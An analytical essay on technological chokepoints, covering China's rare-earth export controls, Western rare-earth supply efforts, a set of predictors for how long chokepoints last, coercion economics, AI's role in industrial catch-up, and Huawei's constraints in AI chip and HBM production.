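On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or temporarily closed assembly lines. British imports of Chinese magnets dropped to 59 tonnes in June, from more than 100 a year earlier.

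The government then granted licences, and magnet exports to the United States had returned to their 2024 average by July. China's total rare-earth exports for the year rose 12.9 percent to a record 62,585 tonnes. But exports of dysprosium oxide had fallen to zero in May, and exports of the seven controlled elements declined over the year. Sanderson considers the most important result to be that China kept selling finished magnets while withholding the materials that foreign companies need to make their own. This method avoids a weakness of the EUV controls, which gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to support domestic suppliers. A carmaker that can still buy cheap Chinese magnets has less reason to support a new magnet factory.

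The controls also seem to have worked politically. Sanderson thinks they probably influenced Trump's decision to reduce tariffs. They were also part of the exchange in which the United States restored its jet-engine licences.

Licensing also gives China information. Applicants must describe how they will use the material and who will buy the product. German carmakers had to promise in writing, for every batch, that they would not use the magnets for military purposes. Many Western manufacturers do not know where all their rare earths come from, so Chinese officials may now understand some of these supply chains better than the companies do.

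On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls, covering five more elements and the equipment for every stage of production. A company outside China would also need a Chinese licence to export certain products to another foreign country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if they were made with Chinese mining, processing or magnet technology. Chinese lawyers compared this requirement to the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the United States uses to restrict foreign-made chipmaking tools.

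China probably could not have enforced such a rule on companies that trade with each other abroad and do not know what is in their components. But its officials could have refused licences to anyone they suspected of breaking it. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and on 7 November, before officials had to enforce the rule, China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 as part of a wider trade deal. The April controls stayed in force.

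China extended its suspension of the new rare-earth controls shortly before it expired, but by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). It also extended a separate suspension covering gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). The two governments were still negotiating a lasting deal. Short extensions let China renew its threat every few weeks without interrupting trade, much as American officials ration aircraft parts for Comac.

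### Japan again

In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, those with civilian and military uses, to Japan's military and to anyone else whose use of them could strengthen it. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had suggested that Japan would help defend Taiwan if China attacked it. In February China's commerce ministry barred exports of these goods to 20 Japanese organisations, including the national space agency and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It put another 20 on a watch list, including the carmaker Subaru and TDK, a large magnet maker.

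The ban is narrower than the 2010 stoppage because ordinary civilian buyers can still get supplies. But many Japanese companies sell to both civilian and military customers, and Chinese officials decide which of them are too close to the military. Bloomberg found that Japan's rare-earth imports fell in January while China's share of them rose. One month of trade data is too little to show how much the ban has hurt, but it does suggest that Japan's other suppliers could not quickly fill the gap.

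### Ore from Myanmar

China itself now depends on Myanmar for heavy rare earths, because it has depleted its own clay deposits and closed most of the mines on them over pollution and illegal mining. In the first ten months of 2025, Myanmar supplied 52 percent of the rare-earth raw materials that China imported. Laos and the United States supplied 24 percent each.

In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel group fighting Myanmar's military government, captured important mines near the Chinese border. It imposed a 20 percent levy on exports. China closed border crossings, and in March 2025 shipments fell to just over 300 tonnes, 89 percent less than a year earlier. Trade recovered quickly in April while the two sides held talks, and in October China agreed to reopen the crossings fully. The fighting in Myanmar and the loss of American ore reduced China's total rare-earth imports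 by 24 percent in 2025, to 101,062 tonnes.

The rebels control most of Myanmar's rare-earth mines, but their leverage is limited. Almost nobody outside China can separate heavy rare earths, so the rebels have nowhere else to sell the ore. They were able to collect a levy, but a long stoppage would have cost them their income. If large separation plants open elsewhere in Asia, the rebels will be able to bargain harder with China.

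China may also have restricted exports of heavy rare earths in April 2025 to save them for its own factories, because its supply from Myanmar had almost stopped a month earlier. Sanderson takes this explanation seriously. It fits the continued growth of magnet exports, since China earns more from a magnet than from the dysprosium in it. It fits less well with the questions about military use, or with the timing two days after Trump's tariffs. The controls probably served both purposes, which would make China less willing to lift them in return for lower tariffs.

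### Building a second supply chain

After the 2010 embargo, Japan began the most sustained effort to replace Chinese supply. In 2011 a state-owned body now called the Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC) and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million to Lynas, which mines rare earths in Australia and separates them in Malaysia. Lynas and Molycorp both struggled when prices collapsed, but Lynas's Japanese lenders eased its loan terms and it survived. Although the two companies differed in other ways, the comparison suggests that a new supplier needs a backer who will keep supporting it after the crisis has passed.

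JOGMEC and Sojitz invested another A$200 million in 2023 to help Lynas produce heavy rare earths. In 2025, fourteen years after the first Japanese investment, Lynas became the first company outside China to separate dysprosium and terbium commercially. Under an agreement announced in March 2026, Lynas will supply its Japanese partners with 5,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year for at least $110 a kilogram, or $550 million a year. Up to 75 percent of Lynas's heavy rare-earth oxides will also go to Japan.

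The United States started later but is spending more. It committed almost $3 billion to rare-earth companies in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 the Defense Department became a shareholder in MP Materials and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $70, the government pays the remaining $40. This protects MP Materials from the low prices that ruined Molycorp, so China can no longer bankrupt the company just by raising quotas. The government calculates these payments from prices published by Asian Metal, a company in Beijing, so an increase in Chinese quotas could still cost American taxpayers a lot of money. By February 2026, however, the market price had risen above the guaranteed one.

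MP Materials has stopped selling ore to China. It began commercial production of neodymium-praseodymium metal in 2025 and planned to start separating dysprosium and terbium in mid-2026. Less Common Metals in Britain makes metals and alloys from both light and heavy rare earths, but it depends on other companies for separated oxides. In August 2025 Lynas warned of "significant uncertainty" about a heavy rare-earth plant it had planned to build in Texas under a $258 million Pentagon contract.

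Companies have announced enough American projects to make up to 50,000 tonnes of sintered magnets a year by 2030. Many such projects will probably never be built, and the factories that do open will need rare-earth metal. The IEA expects that in 2035 existing producers outside China, even after their planned expansions, will meet about half of the demand outside China for mined rare earths, a quarter for refined rare earths and less than a fifth for magnets. Closing the gap would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Governments that spend far more on chips could afford this, so a lack of money alone would not explain a failure to close the gap.

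Goldman Sachs estimates that building a refinery and getting it to full output takes around five years. Refineries that companies began planning after the April 2025 controls are therefore unlikely to run at full capacity before 2030, and they will need trained staff and Chinese-made equipment that China may refuse to export. Other suppliers will probably replace Chinese neodymium and praseodymium first, which Lynas and MP Materials already produce. Replacing Chinese dysprosium and terbium, and magnets in the quantities that carmakers need, will probably take until well into the 2030s. Carmakers could shorten the wait by using magnets with less dysprosium, though these are usually less resistant to heat.

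Stockpiles could protect buyers from short disruptions while new plants are built. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of vulnerable imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. It would run out long before new plants could replace China's supply, but it would have lasted several times as long as the licensing delays of 2025.

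## What predicts whether a chokepoint survives

Public knowledge can't explain why Chinese dysprosium takes longer to replace than Japanese hydrogen fluoride, since textbooks have long described how to separate rare earths and how to make hydrogen fluoride. South Korea replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year, while buyers of Chinese dysprosium will probably need until well into the 2030s to do the same.

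### Market share is a poor guide

Many analysts begin by counting suppliers because it is easy. According to *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, a state holds a chokepoint when it controls the only channel for a critical flow, and nobody holds one when buyers can use several channels.

By that standard, gallium, a metal used in military radar, should give China more leverage than rare earths do. Its production scores close to 9,800 on Akimitsu's concentration index, compared with 8,100 for rare-earth processing. China began restricting gallium exports in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026) reports that the international price rose by 150 percent or more, but finds no public evidence that any military production stopped. Manufacturers used private stocks, bought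 from Japan and obtained Chinese gallium through other countries. China's rare-earth controls, by contrast, soon closed some car assembly lines.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formula that shows why market share can mislead. If a coalition withholds its share of an input, the price of a buyer's foreign supply rises by a factor of

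(1 / (1 − share))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one country's product with another's. A lower σ means that replacement is harder. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which gives these price increases:

| Share withheld | Easy to replace (σ = 6) | Hard to replace (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
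| 50% | 1.15 times | 2.4 times |
| 85% | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| 95% | 1.8 times | 47 times |

A coalition with half of a hard-to-replace input can therefore do more damage than one with 95 percent of an easily replaced input.

South Korea's imports of Japanese polyimide and hydrogen fluoride diverged after Japan tightened its export controls, although Japan had started with almost the same share of both. Over the next eighteen months, according to Kim's customs figures, polyimide imports from Japan averaged 83 percent of their earlier value and hydrogen fluoride imports 12 percent. Japan licensed hydrogen fluoride more strictly, which explains some of the gap, but South Korea also had a domestic hydrogen fluoride producer ready to expand.

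The formula treats σ as fixed, although buyers can find more substitutes in ten years than in one. Several frameworks are meant to capture this. Wilse-Samson's *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* considers how hard a product is to replace and how long new capacity takes to build, as well as how concentrated production is and how much other industries need the product. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds switching costs, qualification periods and inventories.

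*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, provides the most detailed framework. It scores each dependency from 1 to 5 on twelve indicators. One is replacement time, which scores 1 if buyers can restore supply within weeks and 4 if they need one to three years. This helps a government set priorities, but an analyst must first estimate the replacement time, which is harder than choosing the score.

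### Nine predictors

The five cases suggest nine features that affect how long a chokepoint lasts.

Tacit skill delays challengers because they have to make many of the incumbent's mistakes for themselves. In turbine blade casting, the result is low yield. Aakash, in *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”*, a commentary on China's engine programme, puts the yield of established foundries at 50–70 percent and expects a newcomer's to stay in the low tens for years. If an established foundry's yield is 60 percent and a newcomer's is 15 percent, the newcomer has to cast four times as many blades for each good one.

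Interdependent parts make catching up harder because a challenger has to get them all right together. In a turbofan, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can affect the whole system, according to *Why China has not Caught up yet*. Aakash counts about a hundred companies whose products go into a single turbine blade. The number of parts matters less than how much they affect one another. A rare-earth plant has hundreds of tanks, but they all do much the same job.

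The faster the leading technology improves, the less a challenger's progress narrows the gap. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with an EUV light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. That is 40 percent of what ASML's sources produced in 2018, but only a sixth of the roughly 600 watts they produce now. Rare-earth separation has changed much more slowly, so challengers there have a nearly fixed standard to match.

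When failure is expensive, customers insist on a long qualification process for new suppliers and hesitate to switch even after one passes. Long tests also slow learning. A team that can judge a design change in a day can try about 250 changes in a working year, while a team that waits three months for each result can try four.

A challenger must also expect enough sales to recover the cost of entry, which is hard in a market as small as the one for EUV machines. An incumbent can make entry less attractive by cutting its prices. Bromley and colleagues therefore ask whether alternative producers would survive if a supplier lifted its restrictions and flooded the market.

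The number of supplier countries matters because each government that refuses a sale may lose it to another country. But the rule in *Hosting is not capturing* is too strict, since several countries can coordinate their restrictions. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States all restrict exports of advanced chipmaking tools. Larger coalitions are harder to hold together, as Cocom found with machine tools.

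Even a supplier that keeps its market can lose leverage if buyers tolerate inferior substitutes. Russia can make artillery shells on mediocre lathes, but a chipmaker that uses slightly less pure acid may lose money on every wafer. A supplier of durable machines can also lose leverage because buyers can keep using the ones they own and buy more second-hand. It can regain some leverage if those machines need its spare parts and engineers.

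The remaining predictor is the challenger's industrial base, which, unlike the others, depends on who is trying to catch up. German and Japanese machine-tool makers face a strong challenger in China and a weak one in Russia, so the same chokepoint can be secure against one country and not another.

### The five cases compared

In the following table, "strong" means a feature does a lot to protect the supplier's control, and "weak" means it does little. The country in brackets is the main challenger.

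| Predictor | Jet engines (China) | EUV machines (China) | Machine tools (Russia) | Chip chemicals (South Korea) | Rare earths (Japan and the West) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | Strong: foundries learn from failed blades | Strong: few people can make the mirrors | Medium: some work is by hand, but newcomers can learn it | Medium: purification and resist recipes take practice | Medium: the theory is public, but experts are scarce |
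| Interdependent parts | Strong: alloy, cooling and coating affect each other | Strong: about 100,000 parts | Medium: errors add up but rarely stop the machine | Weak: each product is a single material | Medium: many tanks, but nearly identical |
| Pace of the frontier | Weak: engines change slowly | Strong: light sources and optics keep improving | Weak: machines from 2001 still find buyers | Strong for EUV resist, weak for hydrogen fluoride | Weak: the main process dates from the 1960s |
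| Cost of failure and length of qualification | Strong: airliner engines need years of testing | Strong: a faulty scanner can hold up a factory | Weak: inspectors can reject a bad part | Strong: impurities ruin chips | Medium: carmakers test magnets, but oxides are easy to analyse |
| Market size against entry cost | Strong: makers sell new engines at a discount | Strong: about fifty sales a year | Weak: about 22,000 high-end sales a year | Medium: a small market, but affordable plants | Strong: Chinese quotas can push prices below a newcomer's costs |
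| Number of supplier countries | Medium: a handful, including Russia | Strong: one maker, in the Netherlands | Weak: many, including China | Strong for EUV resist, weak for hydrogen fluoride | Strong: China refines 91% of magnet metals |
| Tolerance for inferior substitutes | Strong for airliners, weak for fighters | Medium: DUV machines can do some of the work | Weak: many weapons need only moderate precision | Strong: lost chips cost far more than the chemicals | Medium: some motors can use weaker magnets |
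| Durability and resale | Medium: engines last but need spare parts | Strong: machines need ASML's engineers | Weak: machines last decades and resell easily | Strong: factories use chemicals up every day | Medium: factories use materials up but can stockpile them |
| Challenger's industrial base | Medium: a large industry that started far behind | Medium: strong in electronics, weak in optics | Strong: Russia fell behind in computer control | Weak: Soulbrain had a nearly finished plant | Strong: few experts and little equipment |
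| Replacement time | About four years for the C919; most new fighters already use Chinese engines | Probably about ten years | Russia switched to Chinese machines within about two years | About a year for most hydrogen fluoride; EUV resist still Japanese after seven | Well into the 2030s for heavy rare earths and many magnets |

EUV machines have the most "strong" entries and machine tools the most "weak" ones, which fits the different results of the two embargoes. Split entries are better evidence, because they compare products that face the same challenger. China has replaced foreign engines in its fighters but not in its airliners, where customers tolerate much less wear. South Korea has replaced much more of its hydrogen fluoride than of its EUV resist.

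### Where catch-up worked

China has done much better with etching and deposition tools than with scanners. Etching tools carve the printed pattern into the wafer, and deposition tools coat it with thin films. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's share of the world market for dry-etching tools rose nine percentage points to 11 percent between 2019 and 2024. Its share in deposition rose from 2 to 7 percent, while its share in lithography hardly changed.

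Chinese toolmakers have a larger share at home. They supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Their share exceeded 40 percent in etching and thin-film equipment but was only 18 percent in lithography, where they mostly sold tools for older chips and packaging.

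One of the most successful firms is Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), whose founders had worked at the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials. Its etching tools reportedly work on production lines for 5-nanometre chips (China Daily, *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20*, 2026). *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (China Daily, 2026) puts its average sales growth since 2012 at more than 35 percent a year, a rate that would multiply sales about 67 times in fourteen years. Even so, AMEC had only around 5 percent of the world dry-etch market in 2024, twenty years after its founding.

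The predictors explain much of this success. The market is large, with $18.5 billion of dry-etching tools sold in 2024, and AMEC's founders brought tacit skill with them. Etching steps vary in difficulty, so a chip factory can give a new supplier an easy one and keep its American tools for the rest, and its engineers can measure the result quickly. An etching tool has no component as hard to replace as Zeiss's mirrors.

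China made some of its gains by buying a competitor instead of matching one. It holds 35 percent of the small market for dry-stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist, largely because a Beijing state investor bought the American firm Mattson Technology in 2016. China still has less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most advanced way to apply thin films. In 2025, its chip factories imported record volumes of American-branded tools through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*.

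China succeeded faster in high-speed rail, even though a train crash can kill hundreds of people. In 2004 its railway ministry invited foreign manufacturers to bid to supply high-speed trains, on condition that they transfer technology to Chinese partners. Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada agreed. Siemens of Germany asked for more money and lost, then won an order the next year at a lower price. By 2010 Chinese factories were producing a faster train developed from Kawasaki's design, and China now has more than 45,000 kilometres of high-speed line.

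The foreign train makers had little leverage because four of them, from four countries, were competing for the same enormous order. China also had an established railway industry, and its railway ministry was both the customer and the regulator. The ministry could therefore put new trains into service quickly, but this carried risks. In 2011 a collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people, and investigators blamed faulty signalling equipment and poor management. The danger of failure therefore protects incumbents less when the state controls certification and is willing to accept that danger.

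Chinese battery firms started in a part of the market that incumbents had neglected. Aakash explains that Japanese and South Korean firms had long experience with nickel-manganese-cobalt batteries for consumer electronics, so Chinese firms began with lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper type that Western companies had largely ignored. China spent almost $100 billion to expand the industry and used import controls to create early demand. The Chinese firms then used their experience to enter the market for more expensive batteries.

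Battery makers can test designs quickly, and a driver may accept a shorter range for a lower price. Solar panel makers can also test designs quickly. In the 2000s, Chinese firms bought complete production lines from Western equipment makers, and customers were happy to buy slightly less efficient panels if they were cheap enough. Aakash points out that jet engines have no comparable market for cheaper, inferior models, which leaves a newcomer without customers while it learns. Air forces are a partial exception, since they will accept an engine that wears out quickly.

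### The case the predictors get wrong

Rare earths are the hardest case to explain. On the first four predictors, which concern the technology and its testing, they look almost as easy to replace as machine tools. Someone who relied on those predictors in 2011 would probably have expected Japan to end its dependence on China within a decade. Japan did build alternative supply chains, within several years of the 2010 embargo according to Bromley and colleagues, but China still supplies about three-quarters of its rare earth imports.

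The history of the rare earth industry suggests that the missing factor is price, because a supplier that can keep prices low for years does not need a secret process. Rhône-Poulenc once held a similar lead with similar chemistry, and lost it after Chinese factories learned to separate rare earths more cheaply. The chemistry did not become harder to copy once China was ahead, but low Chinese prices left newcomers struggling to survive. The table includes this factor under market size and entry cost, but only because the outcome is already known.

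By contrast, Japan's hold on hydrogen fluoride was weaker than most predictors suggested. Chipmakers' fear of contamination should have protected Japanese suppliers for years, but one South Korean firm was already close to matching them when the dispute began. A challenger's existing factories can outweigh several other predictors.

The scheme has nine predictors and only five cases, so an analyst can find many sets of weights that reproduce every outcome, and a good fit proves little. The five technologies are also included because control over them survived, and the contrast cases because it failed. A fairer test would start with everything that looked like a chokepoint in 1990 and check what happened to each.

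The outcomes could also change. In 1990 Nikon and Canon led the lithography market, and General Motors owned an important magnet business. If the CJ-1000A engine enters mass production in 2030, the entry for airliners will change substantially.

Several predictors also tend to occur together. EUV machines combine tacit skill, interdependent parts and long qualification, so the case cannot show which of them matters most. Adding up the ratings would count much the same difficulty several times. The ratings are more useful as a list of ways a particular chokepoint could fail.

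### The dilemma of using leverage

None of these predictors determines how hard a buyer will try to catch up, which depends partly on the supplier's behaviour. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $10 billion a year for five years. The expected loss is

expected annual loss = annual risk × yearly damage × years

If the country sees a 2 percent chance each year that a cut-off will begin, it expects to lose $1 billion a year. At 20 percent, it expects to lose $10 billion. A replacement programme that costs $3 billion a year and prevents the whole loss is worthwhile once the annual risk passes

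3 / (10 × 5) = 0.06, or 6 percent.

A country that sees a 2 percent risk will therefore stay dependent, because the programme would cost three times as much as it saved. A single serious threat could raise the perceived risk to 20 percent, at which point the programme would clearly save more than it cost. The threat may win the supplier a concession, but it also gives the buyer a reason to end the dependence. Even if relations later improve, the buyer may keep the new factories running because it has already paid for them.

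This calculation leaves out the years it takes to build an alternative. Suppose building it takes eight years and it then protects the country for twelve. If subsidies of $3 billion a year can stop after the eighth year, the programme costs $2 billion per protected year, and the threshold is 4 percent. If they must continue for all 20 years, it costs $5 billion per protected year, and the threshold is 10 percent. If the programme prevents only half the damage, these thresholds double.

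The simple formula also allows a new cut-off to begin while an old one is still under way. If cut-offs cannot overlap, the expected loss at a 20 percent risk is about $5 billion a year, and the original threshold rises from 6 to nearly 9 percent. The model ignores interest, which makes early spending less attractive, and the fear of a catastrophic loss, which makes it more attractive. A bigger practical problem is that nobody can tell a 4 percent risk of a political decision from a 9 percent risk.

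Suppliers can also raise the threshold. If China holds down rare-earth prices so that a foreign programme needs $6 billion a year instead of $3 billion, the threshold doubles to 12 percent. Selling finished magnets while restricting the materials also raises it, because buyers then expect less damage.

China's chip factories have behaved much as the model predicts. Their use of domestic tools grew after the broad American controls of October 2022. But the government also subsidised domestic toolmakers, and since the end of 2025 it has required new factories to buy at least half their equipment at home, so fear of a cut-off explains only part of the change. The factories also stocked up on foreign tools. Chinese purchases from the five leading foreign toolmakers rose by 66 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, according to the US House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges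 of the Future*.

Sim and colleagues advise governments to hold such leverage in reserve as a deterrent and warn that using it too often speeds up substitution. This is sensible advice for a supplier that wants to preserve its position. But a government that thinks advanced chips will matter most in the next few years may have good reason to use its leverage now, since delaying a rival could be worth more than keeping a threat for the 2040s.

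### Why a supplier might limit itself

Clayton and colleagues model this dilemma as a buyer's choice between accepting the supplier's demands and losing the input. The most the supplier can demand is the difference between what the buyer would earn with the input and without it.

Suppose a bank would earn $100 million with American payment services and $70 million without them. The United States could demand concessions worth up to $30 million. Conceding the full amount would leave the bank with $70 million, the same as if it had refused, so the bank's government gains nothing from access to the better service. The government can help the bank only by improving the domestic alternative. In the simplest version of the model, every government therefore blocks the American service, and the United States loses all its leverage.

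The United States can do better by limiting its demands in advance. If it credibly promises to take only 10 percent of the bank's earnings, the bank keeps $90 million and its government has much less reason to block the service, so the United States gets $10 million instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can make such promises credible, so a powerful state may benefit from rules that bind only itself.

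Complete separation is an extreme result, and their more general model does not require it. Complete separation depends on a supplier that takes everything it can and a domestic alternative that improves as more people use it. Payment systems fit that description, and so do factories where production improves with experience. But building an alternative to an EUV machine takes much longer than changing suppliers. The model also has only one coercing power, whereas the United States and China can threaten each other.

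Another paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger distinguishes between coercing firms and coercing governments. A demand may be easy for a firm to meet but very valuable to the supplier's government, which makes firms tempting targets. For example, German carmakers gave up little by promising not to use Chinese magnets for military purposes, but their promises helped China keep the magnets from arms makers.

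### Whether AI speeds up catch-up

A replacement programme would be more attractive if artificial intelligence made it cheaper. In the earlier example, halving the cost to $1.5 billion a year would lower the threshold from 6 to 3 percent. AI can already help engineers choose designs, simulate them and adjust production machines, but these are only some of the tasks involved in catching up.

Suppose a ten-year programme consists of four years of design and analysis and six years of building, testing and qualification. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the programme still takes 6.4 years. To shorten it much further, AI would also have to reduce the number of physical trials. If a foundry needs forty trials of three months each to perfect a blade, the work will take ten years. An AI system that halved the number of trials by choosing them better would save five years.

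Lam Research tested something similar in an experiment published in 2023. Engineers and algorithms competed to develop an etching recipe at the lowest cost on a simulated tool. Experienced engineers did better at the beginning, while algorithms were more efficient at fine-tuning. Combining the two cost about half as much as using the best engineer alone. AI has improved a lot since then, so it could probably do more of the engineers' work today. But the experiment relied on a simulator that responded like a real tool, and a newcomer may not have the data to build one.

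Aakash makes this objection about jet engines, arguing that simulation is still primitive and that engineers use physical data to correct it more than the other way round. That is too pessimistic about manufacturing in general in 2026, but it is more convincing for failures that appear only after thousands of hours under load, because a newcomer has few old engines to learn from.

China's lithography programme offers some indirect evidence. Its engineers presumably have access to capable AI models, but Tom's Hardware reports that late deliveries of Japanese components have held back production of domestic immersion scanners in 2026. SMIC began testing one of these scanners in September 2025 and does not expect to use it in production lines before 2027. Better design software would not have prevented the late deliveries, although it might eventually help Chinese firms make the components themselves.

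AI will probably help challengers most where engineers can measure results quickly and cheaply, as in etching, battery production and chemical purification. Catching up was already relatively easy in many of these areas. AI will help less with airliner engines, whose durability takes years to prove in service. Incumbents can use the same tools, and they have far more production data to train them on. In a fast-moving industry such as lithography, AI could therefore widen their lead.

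Process-control software also creates a new risk for incumbents. To let a computer run a furnace, a foundry has to record temperatures, settings and defects in detail, and those records may contain patterns its engineers never noticed. A model trained on them could contain much of the skill that once existed only in people's heads, and a thief could copy the model in minutes. The thief would still need a similar furnace, but would know much better how to run it.

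## AI chips

Companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea control most of the steps in making the chips that train and run advanced AI systems. China has spent heavily on replacing these companies. Yet its leading AI chip designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Somala, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Huawei's most urgent problem is a shortage of fast memory.

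### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's parameters and supply data. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight memory stacks. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) needed to match their rated processing power.

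Nvidia leads in design, but its lead over other American firms is shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output in Somala's estimates. American customers can therefore use Google's chips as an alternative when bargaining with Nvidia, but Chinese customers gain little from this competition because the US government can restrict both companies.

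Chip designers need specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany hold roughly three-quarters of that market. In 2025 the US government suspended sales of the software and of jet engines to China for about five weeks. Chinese alternatives cover many design steps but are weakest for the most advanced chips.

TSMC makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced logic chips, and AI takes up little of this capacity. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The rest went into phones, computers and other products, so AI firms could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

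Almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already goes into AI chips, so little can be diverted from other products. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them vertically. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 98 percent chance of working, the whole stack has only a 78 percent chance (0.98¹²). All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV lithography machines, much as chipmakers once helped pay for ASML's research.

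TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded capacity.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle whenever data arrives late. Nvidia links 72 chips closely in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 across 16 racks. Somala thinks Huawei competes best at linking chips. But on paper, Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion. Huawei would therefore need 486 of these chips to match the computing power of one Nvidia rack.

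China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. American developers often have to wait for power. Many want gas turbines, whose hottest blades are about as hard to cast as those in a jet engine.

Forecasts of when China will replace its foreign suppliers differ widely. The consultancy Futurum, in *Escape Velocity*, expects China's AI industry to "break free" in processors by 2027–2028 and in the latest generation of HBM by 2028. Somala expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Both forecasts could be right, because an industry can start to support itself long before it matches the leader.

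| Layer | Leading suppliers | Their share | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Most of the world market | Available, but three to four years behind until at least 2030 (Somala) |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | About three-quarters | Partial; weakest for advanced chips |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | About nine-tenths | After 2030, because it needs EUV machines |
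| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | 2028 (Futurum); too little to catch up by 2030 (Somala) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Most | Available, but large packages may have low yields |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom | Most | Available from Huawei |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI computing power | Available; chips are the constraint |
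| Power | Mostly local utilities | – | Not needed |

### Huawei's memory problem

Somala estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make 5.9 million that year. The gap in computing power is much wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, because each Ascend is far weaker than an Nvidia chip.

Huawei's main manufacturer is SMIC, which has no EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Yield is also a problem. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Huawei has since reduced the size of its logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which makes each die less likely to contain a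 defect. If the 40 percent figure applies to single dies, the standard yield formula implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 58 percent of the smaller dies would work.

Even a low yield would not explain why Huawei makes so few chips. Somala's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950-type chips, which contain 2.14 million logic dies. A wafer holds about 143 of these dies. At a 58 percent yield, SMIC would need about 26,000 wafers a year, or 2,200 a month. At 10 percent, it would need 12,500 a month. Industry estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month, though phone chips take up much of it.

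Memory is scarcer. Somala reconstructs Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available to it:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not standard HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the input. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data, so the chip's slower memory matters less. The 910C depends on foreign suppliers for logic dies as well as memory. A teardown found that its logic dies came from TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

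The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly, but Somala expects that in 2028 Nvidia will still have about 11 times as much usable HBM as China can make. Somala also expects Nvidia to get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, because Nvidia's logic dies are improving faster. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1/(11 × 9), or 1 percent, as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise this to about 11 percent.

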